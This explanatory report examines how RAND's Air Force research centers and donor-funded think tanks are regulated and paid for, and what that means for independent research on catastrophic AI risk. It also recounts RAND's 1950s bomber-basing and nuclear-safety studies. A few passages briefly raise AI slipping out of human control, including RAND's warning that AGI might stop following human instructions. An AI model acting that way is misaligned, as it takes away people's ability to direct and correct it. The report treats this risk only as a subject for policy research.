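# Government contracts, private donors and the independence of AI policy research in the United States

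## What the two kinds of organization are and what independence means for each

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a private organization, or a separate unit inside one, that works for a federal agency under a long-term agreement. Its sponsor is the agency that funds it, oversees it and is responsible for its overall use. Its operator is the university, nonprofit or company that runs it. A philanthropic think tank often does similar research for policymakers, but it is funded mainly by gifts and grants from foundations and individual donors. Both advise Washington on artificial intelligence, and both claim to be independent. An FFRDC can support that claim with a federal regulation and a signed agreement, while a think tank has to rely on its own practices and on how many donors it could lose and still operate.

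### What FFRDCs do and why the government uses them

FFRDCs come in three kinds. Research and development laboratories do science and build hardware. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy, and the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Systems engineering and integration centers help agencies specify, buy and connect large technical systems such as military communications networks; the nonprofit MITRE runs one for the Pentagon. Study and analysis centers write reports for agencies on questions such as which aircraft to buy, how to keep trained soldiers from leaving, or what an adversary is likely to do next.

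RAND, a nonprofit research organization based in California, operates four FFRDCs, which it describes as devoted exclusively to studies and analysis. Project AIR FORCE dates from 1946 and is the Air Force's only FFRDC for studies and analysis. The Arroyo Center has worked for the Army since 1982. The National Defense Research Institute serves the Office of the Secretary of War (the Secretary of Defense, until the department took its second name in 2025), the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy and the Marine Corps. The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center works for the Department of Homeland Security.

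The official reason for using an FFRDC, rather than hiring analysts or putting each study out to bid, is that it meets a special long-term need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. In practice, government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit some specialists. A company that hopes to sell the Air Force a bomber is a poor choice to advise on whether the Air Force needs one, and its rivals would refuse to show it their cost data. A center that sells only advice and expects to operate for decades avoids both problems.

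### What the regulation requires

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for buying goods and services, sets out the basic rules for FFRDCs in *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An FFRDC gets closer access than an ordinary contractor to government staff, equipment and facilities, and to the files of the government and its suppliers, even when these are sensitive or proprietary. In return, it must act in a way that suits this special relationship, operate in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", stay free of organizational conflicts of interest (ties that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage over others), and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor.

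The regulation defines "sponsor", "primary sponsor" and "nonsponsor" but not "objectivity" or "independence", so a reader has to infer what those two words mean from the duties around them. Most of these duties concern outsiders: the center must not have a stake in a product or exploit what it learns from one firm to compete with another. The center must also disclose all its affairs to its sponsoring agency, so an FFRDC that hid a side business would be in breach. A sponsor could pick every one of the center's topics without causing a breach. Sponsors do have a large say in topics, and in the yearly staff-year ceilings that cap how much technical work a defense center may take on.

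Each center needs a written sponsoring agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* sets out what the agreement, or failing that the agency's own policies, must cover:

- the center's purpose and mission;
- how the two sides will end the relationship in an orderly way, settle debts and divide assets;
- how to identify the center's retained earnings, and a plan for using them;
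- a ban on competing with other firms when a federal agency asks for proposals, except for the job of running an FFRDC;
- whether the center may take work from anyone besides the sponsor and, if so, from whom and by what procedure.

A sponsoring agreement can take different forms. At the Department of Energy, the contract award document is the agreement, under a departmental rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *970.3501-1 Sponsoring agreements*.

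The last three items on the list are important for understanding where private money can enter. Retained earnings are one possible source of an operator's own funds, which it can spend on questions no client has asked. The ban on competing need not cover the parent organization's other operations, so an operator can run an FFRDC alongside a quite different business. (A study of the F-22 fighter at the Institute for Defense Analyses, another FFRDC operator, is the instructive case on how well the conflict and competition rules work in practice.) A "nonsponsor" may be an organization outside the federal government, including a nonprofit. The general rules do not prevent a foundation from paying for work at an FFRDC if the sponsoring agreement allows it and the private sector cannot otherwise supply the work.

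Setting up a center is deliberately slow. The sponsor must confirm that no existing source can do the job, give public notice, notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and get the agency head's approval. It also needs enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work objectively. An agency must report to Congress and then wait 60 days before it spends Defense Department money on an FFRDC that did not exist before June 2, 1986. Once the center is running, the sponsor must keep its support reasonably continuous, "consistent with" the agency's needs. This is the closest the rules come to protecting a center from a punitive budget cut, but the qualification removes much of that protection because the agency decides what it needs.

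A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, but the parties can renew it repeatedly, for up to five years each time. Before each extension, the sponsor must carry out a comprehensive review of whether the need for the center still exists and at what level, whether another source could meet it, whether the management keeps costs under control, and whether the center still satisfies the conditions for having one. The sponsor must also assess how well the center serves it, which under the regulation includes objectivity and independence as well as quick response, up-to-date expertise and familiarity with the sponsor's needs. The head of the agency makes the final decision. A sponsor that wants to leave must tell the other agencies that use the center and give them a chance to take it over. If none does, the center has to be wound down.

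So the agency that the center advises also judges the center's independence. The agency has some reason to judge fairly, since it has to live with the results of bad advice, and a review every five years gives the center more time than an annual contract would. But if the agency resents a finding, it still conducts the review. The FFRDC rules give no outside body a vote on renewal, and they give the center no right to appeal or to publish. Under a neighboring provision on research contracts in general, agencies should share results, subject to national security and their own regulations. Anything more specific depends on the individual contract.

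### The old text and the 2025 rewrite

The FFRDC rules now exist in two versions with different section numbers. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation, and the council that maintains it began posting model replacement text. That text moves the FFRDC rules from 35.017 and its subsections to 35.401 through 35.409.

The old text is still the codified regulation, but agencies now mostly use the new one. The official edition of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that took effect on March 13, 2026 still prints *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* (2026) under its old number and in its old wording, and RAND's description of its centers also cites 35.017. Agencies can depart from the codified text through a "class deviation", a standing instruction that covers a whole category of contracts. The Department of Commerce (2025), for instance, adopted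 all the rewritten parts in a single deviation, effective January 15, 2026. The law firm Wiley reports, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the model deviations.

Formal rulemaking followed in June, when OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three batches of proposed rules. The proposal that covers research contracts came out on September 18, with comments due by October 19 and no date for a final rule. On November 9, OMB's deputy director for management, Eric Ueland, described the overhaul as still "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

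The differences between the old and new versions matter little here. Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting*, a line-by-line comparison from July 2025, shows that the duties of objectivity, freedom from conflicts and disclosure all carry over, as do the contents of the sponsoring agreement, the five-year limit, the review and the rules on termination. Most of the edits turn "shall" into "must" and break long paragraphs into lists, but a few go slightly further. The old text stated that it was "not the Government's intent" for a center to use its privileged access to compete with the private sector; the new text forbids it. The new text also calls for at least one public notice 90 days before the agency sets up a center, where the old text referred the reader to another section. Finally, the general policy on outside work now refers to work for "agencies" other than the sponsor.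 The rewritten section on sponsoring agreements still lists nonprofits among the possible nonsponsors, which weighs against reading this change as a new limit on private funders.

The September 2026 proposal could differ from the 2025 model text. The summary of its main changes in ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) mentions none to FFRDCs, which suggests but doesn't prove that there are none. The proposal would also abolish a general five-year cap on federal contracts. That cap is in a different part of the regulation from the FFRDC limit, and National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) notes that removing it would leave other regulatory limits on duration in place.

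### How a philanthropic think tank gets its money

Grants to think tanks are either general or restricted. A general grant, which foundations usually call general operating support, can pay for anything within the organization's charitable purposes, including rent, salaries, or a study that no one outside the organization requested. A restricted grant pays for a purpose written into the grant agreement, such as a research program, a fellowship or a single report. Grants of either type commonly run for one to three years, and some arrive in installments that depend on progress reports.

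General funding protects independence better than restricted funding, but the labels can mislead. A general grant to an institute that works only on AI is, in effect, a grant for work on AI. A restricted grant with a loosely worded purpose may leave researchers more freedom than a general grant from a donor who is known to have strong views and will soon decide whether to renew it.

Unless the grant agreement promises otherwise, a donor can decide not to renew a grant without reviewing the think tank's work, giving reasons or helping it find another donor. Donors leave for many reasons unrelated to the quality of the research, such as a new foundation president, a fall in the stock market or a change of strategy. A think tank with forty donors can withstand the loss of one, but such a broad base is hard to build in AI policy because a single grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, funds much of the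 field. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Several think tanks that seem independent of one another may therefore depend on the same funding decision.

No public regulation like the one for FFRDCs governs think tanks' independence. American law treats most think tanks as charities. It bars them from election campaigns, limits their lobbying, prohibits insiders from taking the surplus and requires a public annual return, which generally need not name donors. It does not require their research to be objective, or stop a donor from choosing the topic, asking to see a draft or funding only people who already agree. Many think tanks have their own policies on donors and publication, and some take them very seriously, but the board that wrote a policy can rewrite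 it, and no outside agency checks compliance. The terms that matter most are in grant agreements, which neither side has to publish.

The organization with more rules is not necessarily the more independent one. A think tank with general funds already in hand can choose a subject at any time and publish when the work is done, without asking a government office for permission. But it has no privileged access to classified or proprietary data, so it may not have much to publish on some subjects.

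### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Since "independent" can mean so many things, it helps to ask about specific powers.

1. Who chooses the question? This is the easiest power to overlook, because it leaves so little evidence. If a funder suppresses a report there is a draft, an angry author and perhaps a newspaper story. If nobody commissions the report, there is nothing to find.
2. Who pays? Often the payer also chooses the question, but not always. Congress appropriates money that an agency then spends, and a donor may give to an operator that picks its own topics.
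3. Who can delay or stop publication? Outright bans are rare. A security review that drags on, or a request for one more round of comments, can have the same effect if the decision in question gets made in the meantime.
4. Who can end the money, how quickly, and after what procedure? A funder need not use this power for it to work. Researchers who know that renewal is coming up may soften a conclusion without anyone asking them to.

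For each of these, having formal power is different from using it. A sponsor may hold a veto for thirty years without using it, and a donor with no contractual rights may get whatever changes it wants with a phone call.

### What would count as taking catastrophe seriously

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would seriously harm or set back human civilization worldwide, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over advanced AI. Every funder would say it takes these risks seriously, so checking that claim requires a test that an organization could fail. A reasonable test has three parts.

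First, somebody studies the extreme outcomes themselves, for example by examining how human extinction would come about, how likely it is and what might prevent it, even if the answers are very uncertain. A report on AI and military logistics that only mentions extinction in its preface does not qualify.

Second, the findings are published. This is hard to apply to classified studies, because one can change a government's policy while the public learns nothing for decades. The change shows that the sponsor was willing to listen, but outsiders can't check the study for errors, and for risks on this scale errors could do serious harm. It seems fair to count a secret study as a partial pass, and to ask when, if ever, the government released it.

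Third, conclusions that the funder does not want to hear stay in the final text, and the people who reached them keep the means to continue their work. Which conclusions are unwelcome depends on the funder. An air force might not want to hear that its own bombers or bombs endanger the country. For a donor who gives money because he fears a catastrophe from AI, an alarming report only confirms what he already believed. His grantees' independence would be tested if they found that the danger is small, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

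## How the Air Force chooses and pays for RAND studies today

Only generals and civilians of equal rank in the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, can commission a study from Project AIR FORCE. RAND's *Work with Us* describes two ways to do so. Project AIR FORCE funds core research from its own line in the federal budget, and the department's leaders choose the topics once a year. Add-on research can begin at any time, and the office that requests it pays for it.

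### From idea to approved study

Suppose a general in the Pacific wants to know how long an air base could keep launching aircraft under repeated drone attack. If he wants core money, he needs to have his proposal ready in January, when the department's Office of Studies, Analyses, and Assessments asks for topics from across the department. The office vets and ranks the proposals. In June, a steering group chaired by the vice chiefs of the Air Force and the Space Force approves the research plan, and work begins on October 1, the first day of the federal fiscal year. If he misses the January call, he has to wait a year or find the money himself.

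If the general has the money, he contacts RAND directly. They write a project description together, and RAND works out the cost. The general then accepts the figure and sends the package to the studies office for approval. RAND advises clients to do this early in the fiscal year because of the center's staff-year ceiling.

The Air Force stays involved in a study after approving it. The service's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), a document supporting its budget request, says that the steering group both approves and monitors the research. It also says that the sponsoring agreement requires a general or a civilian of equivalent rank to sponsor each project and stay involved "on a continuing basis". This could be awkward if the sponsor moves to another post and the successor has no interest in the subject.

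RAND's researchers have no vote in these decisions, and RAND's outline of the core process does not give them a step of their own. But the procedure does not bar them from suggesting a topic to a general, who may then submit it in January. They have a formal role in add-on work because they help write the project description, which sets the scope. If a general asks how AI could speed up the choice of targets, for example, a researcher could propose adding a section on how operators would notice that the system had gone wrong and shut it down, and the general might well agree. However, if no general or senior civilian wants a topic, RAND's staff cannot put it before the steering group or spend the center's budget line on it.

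### The contract and its task orders

The Air Force pays for RAND studies through one large contract. HigherGov's *FA701422D0001*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record, shows that the Air Force awarded it to RAND in September 2021 without competition, with a maximum value of $347.4 million. The Air Force could place orders until September 30, 2026, and RAND has until March 31, 2027 to finish the work. The previous contract, also awarded to RAND without competition, had a maximum value of $265.2 million, according to HigherGov's *FA701416D1000*.

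A contract of this kind sets terms and an upper limit, and the Air Force then buys research through task orders, which the records often call delivery orders. It buys core research in bulk, with one order covering a year's work. HigherGov's *FA701422D0001-FA701424F0408* shows a $31.7 million order, labeled "RAND FY25 CORE PLAN", that paid for the year starting in October 2024. Add-on studies usually get separate orders. Federal Compass' *FA701422D0001* lists twenty orders from the contract's first year. One is for $33.1 million, presumably for that year's core plan, and the other nineteen range from about $100,000 to $1.2 million.

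The two are not always easy to tell apart. HigherGov's *FA701422D0001-FA701425F0240* shows that in August 2025 the Air Force placed a separate $2.4 million order for two studies, one on the future fleet of refueling aircraft and one on air defense for dispersed bases. Their project numbers begin with "PAFC25" and their money came from the same office as the core plan's, which suggests that they were core studies too. If so, the Air Force does not always wait until October to order core studies.

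The core budget grew considerably more slowly than prices between 2014 and 2024. HigherGov's *RAND Project Air Force* puts it at $33.0 million in 2014 and $38.4 million in 2024, a rise of about 17 percent. The Air Force requested $39.7 million for 2025. Much of the center's other income seems to come from add-on work. By April 2025 the Air Force had committed either $237 million or $273 million under the contract (HigherGov gives both totals), while the core budget line for fiscal years 2022 to 2025 came to about $150 million. On those figures, individual offices paid for roughly a third to a half of the work, though the records are inconsistent.

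The Air Force pays RAND's costs through the study orders and pays its fee separately. HigherGov's *FA701422D0001-FA701426F0028* shows a $953,000 order from January 2026 titled "Need for Fee 2025". Even if RAND could spend the whole fee on research of its own choosing, the money would fund about one study.

### The staff-year ceiling and what a study of AI would displace

Congress sets the staff-year ceiling for the defense FFRDCs each year. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, as of May 2025, gives a ceiling of 6,053 staff-years for all ten centers. The five study and analysis centers, three of which RAND runs, share 1,148 of these. Sponsors usually request far more staff-years than the overall ceiling allows. Because the ceiling limits staff time, a center may have no room for a study even when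 an office has plenty of money for it.

The table shows how much of the available staff time a study of catastrophic AI risk would take up, using two hypothetical cases. In the first, the Air Force asks for a one-year study of how the United States might lose control of an advanced AI system and what the armed forces could do about it, and the study takes five staff-years. The second is a larger program of 25 staff-years, enough for several linked studies. The department's figures do not include Project AIR FORCE's own allocation, so the last row is based on the assumption that it gets an equal fifth of the study centers' share.

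| Ceiling | Staff-years | Share used by a 5-staff-year study | Share used by a 25-staff-year program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten defense FFRDCs | 6,053 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| Five study and analysis centers | 1,148 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Project AIR FORCE (assumed equal fifth) | 230 | 2.2% | 10.9% |

The cost is harder to pin down. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported in 2019 that the five study centers received roughly $400 million a year. Divided by 1,148 staff-years, that comes to about $350,000 each, in the prices of the mid-2010s. As a check, GAO figures for the Software Engineering Institute, a defense FFRDC of a more technical kind, work out at about $410,000 per staff-year in 2021. The five-staff-year study would therefore cost between $1.7 million and $2.1 million. (HigherGov's own staffing estimates imply less than half as much, but they are a vendor's guesses.)

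The work that the study would displace depends on how it is funded. As core research, it would take 5 to 7 percent of a plan the size of the 2025 one and displace one or two studies like those on refueling and base defense. As an add-on, it would come with its own money but still use staff-years. If the staff-year ceiling had been reached, it might displace projects like the $1.0 million study of the change from Minuteman to Sentinel nuclear missiles in HigherGov's *FA701422D0001-FA701426F0013* and the $950,000 study of space-based interceptors in HigherGov's *FA701422D0001-FA701426F0029*. At the same cost per staff-year, those two projects need about five staff-years in total.

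So such a study is still possible under the ceiling, but it would have to compete with projects that particular generals have already said they need. It would take only five staff-years, which a determined vice chief could probably find.

### Which AI questions the Air Force has bought

The clearest AI purchase in the 2025 and 2026 records is an add-on order from July 18, 2025, listed by Starbridge, another vendor of contract data. It is for a study of how to combine leadership assessments with AI when choosing command teams. Other Project AIR FORCE orders from that spring and summer cover the finances of major Air Force contractors, the survival of casualties at remote bases, and the medical part of a future operating concept.

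In February 2026 the Air National Guard paid $1.38 million for a study of collaborative combat aircraft, according to HigherGov's *FA701422D0001-FA701426F0052*. These uncrewed aircraft are meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, so the study is related to AI, but its stated subject is whether they can work with other forces' equipment.

Published reports show a similar pattern. In July 2026, RAND's *All Publications* list for Project AIR FORCE showed one hundred titles. Four include the words "artificial intelligence": one on making sense of intelligence information, two on tracking objects in space, and one on the AI workforce. The list has no dates, and some of the work is probably from before 2025. None of the titles mentions loss of control, human extinction or any other catastrophe from AI.

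Several do concern nuclear catastrophe. A four-volume series called *Denial Without Disaster* is about how to keep a war with China over Taiwan below the nuclear threshold, and two more reports present a model for assessing the risk of escalation in a nuclear crisis. The third volume of the series covers China's thresholds for using nuclear weapons, and the fourth covers the paths that might lead it to use them first. Judging by their titles, these reports directly address how a catastrophe could begin, and RAND has published them. The Air Force evidently will pay for research on catastrophes that its own bombers and missiles could help cause.

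But the public record has large gaps. The contract data list the 2025 core plan as a single $31.7 million line with no topics, so the plan could include an AI study that outsiders can't see. RAND also keeps drafts, informal papers and unreleased project information on a portal open only to Air Force personnel. Whether the public sees a study can depend on the sponsor, as when the Army delayed the release of a RAND study on Iraq. An Air Force study on catastrophic AI risk could therefore exist, though there is no public sign of one.

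In its review of 2025, RAND warned that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at most mental tasks, might stop following human instructions. RAND did not say in the review who paid for its work on this risk. The review's Air Force entry is about protecting bases in the Pacific from missiles and drones.

### The case for letting the client choose

A general who proposed a study, stayed involved with it and perhaps paid for it is more likely to read the result than one who receives it unrequested. He also has a decision to make, which tends to keep researchers away from questions whose answers would change nothing. Independent researchers who choose their topics freely often have neither advantage.

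Access to military information is another reason to use a study center. The Army told GAO that one project had to go to a study center because it required knowledge of the military's planning scenarios. A Pentagon pilot program that gave FFRDC researchers quicker access to sensitive data had enrolled 33 projects by September 2019, four of them at Project AIR FORCE. GAO reported that participants said the streamlined process made it feasible to use such data at all. This access could matter a good deal for AI research, because a researcher who wants to know how an AI system might fail inside a command network will learn more from the network's real design than from public descriptions of it.

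Sponsors also argue that a long relationship helps researchers say unwelcome things. *The Role of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers* (1995), a review by the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's outside scientific advisers, reports some sponsors' view that the department's own analysts can absorb its doctrine and assumptions and come under pressure from commanders on controversial issues. These sponsors thought private centers were better protected from both. Their argument is plausible, but they controlled the arrangement they were praising and wanted to keep it.

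### The case against it

The objection is that at every stage someone in the Air Force decides what RAND will study. Generals ask about what they are responsible for, and no command is responsible for preventing the loss of human control over AI. A topic like that could go unstudied without anyone opposing it, because no general thought it was his job to propose it. The test for core research makes this more likely, since a topic must be critical to the department and within the center's established competencies. Criticism from Congress and industry also makes it more likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) reports a long-running complaint about "mission creep", in which centers spread into new fields or take on new clients.

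The steering group is the best answer to this objection. Its chairs are responsible for whole services, and the 2019 budget document says that the core agenda deals mainly with medium- and long-term problems, so they could approve a study that no single command needs. But the same document defines independence as freedom from parochial influences that may not serve "the best interest of the Air Force at large". The Defense Science Board similarly wanted centers to be independent of "interests that may conflict with sponsor interests". These standards would protect a researcher from an aircraft maker or a single overprotective command. But they don't help much if the service as a whole would rather not ask the question, even though the federal regulation refers to the public interest.

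Officials higher up also seem poorly placed to notice what is missing. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon office in charge of the FFRDC program did not get yearly information on how well the centers were performing. GAO was worried about duplicated work and money that could be better used elsewhere, but the same lack of information would also make it hard for the office to notice when no center is doing an important study.

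Most of the historical argument was about whether private firms should get the work. Congress ordered the 1995 review after years of criticism, and the Defense Science Board found that people trusted the quality of the centers' research but not the department's way of assigning it. Companies complained that the centers received work that should have gone out to bid, and that outsiders could not check the decisions. The Board wanted to keep the study centers outside competition but have an independent panel review how the department used them. Two years later another Board report, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, called the lack of competition for much FFRDC work unjustified. More competition might have saved money, but it would not have led to more research on neglected topics, because the winning firm would have taken its questions from the same generals.

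The 1995 review does bear on neglected topics where it discusses the ceilings, which at that time limited spending. The Board thought the ceilings had helped push the centers' parent organizations to look for other business. It proposed to lift them and, in exchange, to let those organizations expand beyond their core work only when the Pentagon judged this to be in the country's best interest. A ceiling is still in place, and RAND has looked to gifts for some of its freedom. *How We Are Funded* says that RAND relies on them for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. Under the Board's proposal, the Pentagon might have had a veto over that work too.

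## RAND's Air Force studies of bomber vulnerability and accidental detonation, 1946–1958

RAND's researchers once had much more say over what they studied than they do under today's yearly agenda. In the 1950s some of them used that freedom to study two ways American nuclear forces might bring on a catastrophe, both uncomfortable subjects for the Air Force, RAND's main client. One team worked out how a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of the country's bombers on the ground, which would have made such an attack tempting. Fred Iklé, another analyst, studied how an American weapon might go off by accident or be set off by a single person.

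### The 1946 contract and the separation from Douglas

As the Second World War ended, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had helped win it. In September 1945, Franklin Collbohm, an executive at Douglas Aircraft, brought him a plan to do so. Arnold agreed before Collbohm had finished describing it, according to Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*. Arnold and General Curtis LeMay then found $10 million in unspent war funds to start the project. According to RAND's *Our History*, the Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946 under a contract with Douglas.

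In a book for its fiftieth anniversary in 1996, RAND set out the founders' principles for the project. The project would cover nearly everything that concerned the Air Force, including broad policy, with special emphasis on the long term. Its analysts would have ready access to decision makers but would not have to follow the service's doctrine, and RAND would choose its own subjects "as much as possible".

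An anniversary book is unlikely to include complaints, and the generals also gave orders. LeMay asked for one of the project's first studies, on whether a satellite was feasible, and allowed three weeks for it because he knew the Navy had commissioned reports on the same subject. RAND delivered its report two days before the Navy's arrived.

The arrangement also created a conflict of interest, since Douglas sold aircraft to the service that its RAND staff advised. According to Wikipedia's *RAND Corporation*, the company's executives were worried by late 1947 that the connection could cause problems with future hardware contracts. The Air Force chief of staff approved a separation in February 1948. RAND became a California nonprofit on May 14 and took over the contract on November 1. On this account, the push for an independent RAND came at least partly from Douglas's desire to protect its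 sales.

The Ford Foundation helped to finance the new corporation, so RAND's independence rested on philanthropy as well as on its Air Force contract. Ford's help made it easier for RAND to leave Douglas, but the Air Force remained the client and paid for studies like the one on bomber bases.

Collbohm, who became RAND's president, seems to have taken independence from the weapons business seriously. In the 1950s senior officials and Air Force officers asked whether RAND would take on the systems engineering of the intercontinental ballistic missile. He refused because he thought the work would change RAND unacceptably. Bruno Augenstein, who worked on RAND's missile studies, recalls in RAND's anniversary book that some colleagues thought Collbohm was overstating the problem. But the job would have given RAND a stake in a weapon it was also supposed to judge.

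### Four ways to base a bomber force

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter led a small team that included Fred Hoffman, Robert Lutz and Henry Rowen. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), usually known by its report number, R-266, presents their results in nearly 400 pages.

Most of the bombers planned for 1956 were B-47s, about 1,600 including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could reach a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling. The main Soviet industrial targets were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of the B-47s at home in peacetime and move nearly all the combat-ready wings overseas once a war began. They would stay at the overseas bases for several days before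 their first strike and return there between strikes.

The plan to operate from overseas bases put the bombers close to their targets, but also close to Soviet bombers. About a third of the planned bases were within reach of Soviet light bombers, and all were within reach of medium ones. About five-sixths were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. The RAND team compared improved versions of this plan with ways of operating from the United States.

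| System | Where the bombers operate from in wartime | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Bases near the Soviet Union | Middling cost against a small attack; cost rises steeply against a larger one |
| Intermediate overseas bases | Overseas bases farther back | Worst overall: longer flights, and little added safety from atomic attack |
| Air refueling | The United States, with tanker aircraft | Bombers much safer, but tankers take most of the budget |
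| Ground refueling | The United States, with short stops at overseas bases | Cheapest, and least affected by the size of a Soviet attack |

Tankers were an expensive way to extend a bomber's range because each additional tanker added less distance. A B-47 system that could reach 3,600 nautical miles with tankers cost three times as much as one without refueling, rising to five times as much at 4,200 miles and ten times at 5,200. A refueling base added only about 15 percent to the cost of buying a wing of B-47s and operating it from the United States for three years, not counting the costs of defending the base and repairing damage. In one calculation, the team estimated that a summer campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets would cost 3.2 times as much with air refueling as with ground refueling.

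A single high-altitude Soviet strike with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers based in the United States if they had too little warning to fly away. With enough warning, the loss fell below 20 percent. At most overseas bases the bombers could not escape in time, and a few Soviet bombs could destroy most of those that had survived the attack on the United States.

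The team then asked how each system would do if the Soviet Union were stronger than expected. Against 30 Soviet bombs and 200 bombers, the advanced overseas bases came between the two American-based systems in cost. Against 120 bombs and 400 bombers, they cost as much as the air-refueled system. The ground-refueled force did well in both cases.

The advantage of using bases near Soviet territory only for refueling was that the bombers were usually elsewhere. The Soviet Union could build more bombs to attack additional bases and more powerful ones to destroy blast shelters. However, a bomber that stopped for only two or three hours was hard to catch on the ground, whatever the size of the Soviet stockpile, and attacking an empty base would mostly waste bombs. The Air Force could make the bombers even harder to catch by using feints, dummy aircraft and irregular schedules.

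This is a good way to choose when the most important number is unknown, and nobody in Washington knew how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956. A base system that worked only if there were few of them was a gamble. Wohlstetter and colleagues were fairly open about the limits of their result. They had considered only the bombers already planned and, in most of the campaign analyses, only one set of industrial targets. Overseas bases would do better against moving armies, where plans had to change quickly, and would look better generally if the Soviet force proved much smaller than expected.

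For the bombers at home, the team wanted more radar, emergency crews at bases that would get little warning, and an evacuation plan separate from the plan of attack. It also wanted evacuation to begin at a lower level of warning than a full national alert, perhaps low enough that the bombers would be sent away two or three times a year. The Air Force could then save its bombers without first deciding whether it was at war.

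The report measured success by how cheaply the United States could destroy Soviet industry. The team's follow-up, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), shows more clearly why the report mattered for preventing a war. If U.S. bombers were numerous but unprotected, the Soviet Union could win by striking first, but not otherwise. It would then have a strong reason to attack, even if it had not wanted a war. Buying more bombers would not solve this, because what mattered was how many could still fly after an attack.

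### Briefings and partial adoption

The team spent a long time arguing its case in person before R-266 appeared in April 1954. In 1952, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had asked RAND to speed up the study. The team finished this phase in 1953, wrote a short version, and presented it throughout the Air Force's headquarters staff and at several commands. An Air Force committee reported its own analysis of the study that September.

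The Air Force adopted some of the advice, but it is hard to say how much of the change was due to RAND. From early 1954 it planned to operate some B-47 wings from the United States and stage them through overseas bases, much as the team proposed. But the earlier plan already called for heavy bombers to operate in roughly that way, and most of the overseas sites the Air Force had already chosen were suitable for refueling. Wohlstetter and colleagues themselves attributed the recent changes to the growing Soviet stockpile.

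James Digby, whom Wohlstetter thanks in R-266 for advice on air defense, remembered more resistance from the Air Force. He writes in the RAND anniversary book that it heeded the recommendations later, around 1960, when Rowen argued for moving the Atlas missile from an above-ground launcher to an underground silo. Digby describes the original advice as hardening structures so that the force could survive, but the 1954 report mainly recommended having the bombers gone from their bases when the bombs fell. It favored hardening for fuel systems and other fixed facilities but found blast protection inadequate for bombers if the enemy used large bombs.

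The team kept working on the problem after the report came out. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) wrote in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses the team had recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived with essentially no warning.

The 1956 follow-up also shows that the Air Force had left much undone. RAND found that the American warning system still had large gaps and that the bombers responded too slowly even to evacuate. It recommended about fifty measures, including aircraft shelters, which made more sense against the inaccurate missiles RAND expected than against enemy bombers. The whole program would cost about 5 percent of planned government spending on the bomber force and its defense, and the urgent measures needed less than $60 million.

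RAND also bluntly criticized the official war games, including some at the highest levels. In these games the Soviet attack devastated the United States but the bombers still escaped to retaliate, largely because the designers had assumed there would be enough warning. A sensible enemy would fly around or under the radar, so officials had been reassured by a result that they had built into the game.

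### Iklé and the risk of an accidental detonation

Protecting the bombers from a surprise attack could increase the risk of an accidental detonation. A force that has to leave at short notice needs crews and weapons close at hand, and the more often people handle armed weapons, the more chances there are for an accident.

In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a RAND memorandum dated October 15, 1958, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons and making more use of environmental sensors, which would keep a warhead from firing until they detected signs of authorized use. For a bomb, one such sign might be a long fall from an aircraft. A fire in a hangar would not produce that signal, and an airman trying to set off the bomb could not easily fake it.

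Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* includes a recollection that appears to be Iklé's. He was worried because a single person sometimes had access to a weapon and could have caused an unauthorized explosion alone. Deterrence, he writes, "cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman". He also says that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, which is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that still proposed them in October 1958. He may have misremembered the date or been thinking of an earlier device.

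An accidental nuclear explosion had never happened, so nobody could estimate its probability by counting past cases. Weapons engineers had tried to get around this by asking what risk would be acceptable. *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, by the Stanford professor Hellman, describes one such attempt by Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Its premise was that accidental detonations could acceptably kill about as many Americans a year, on average, as natural disasters such as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. Hellman says he does not necessarily agree.

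Suppose, for illustration, that natural disasters kill 200 people a year and one accidental explosion would kill 100,000. The acceptable rate under this method is one explosion every 500 years, because that also averages 200 deaths a year.

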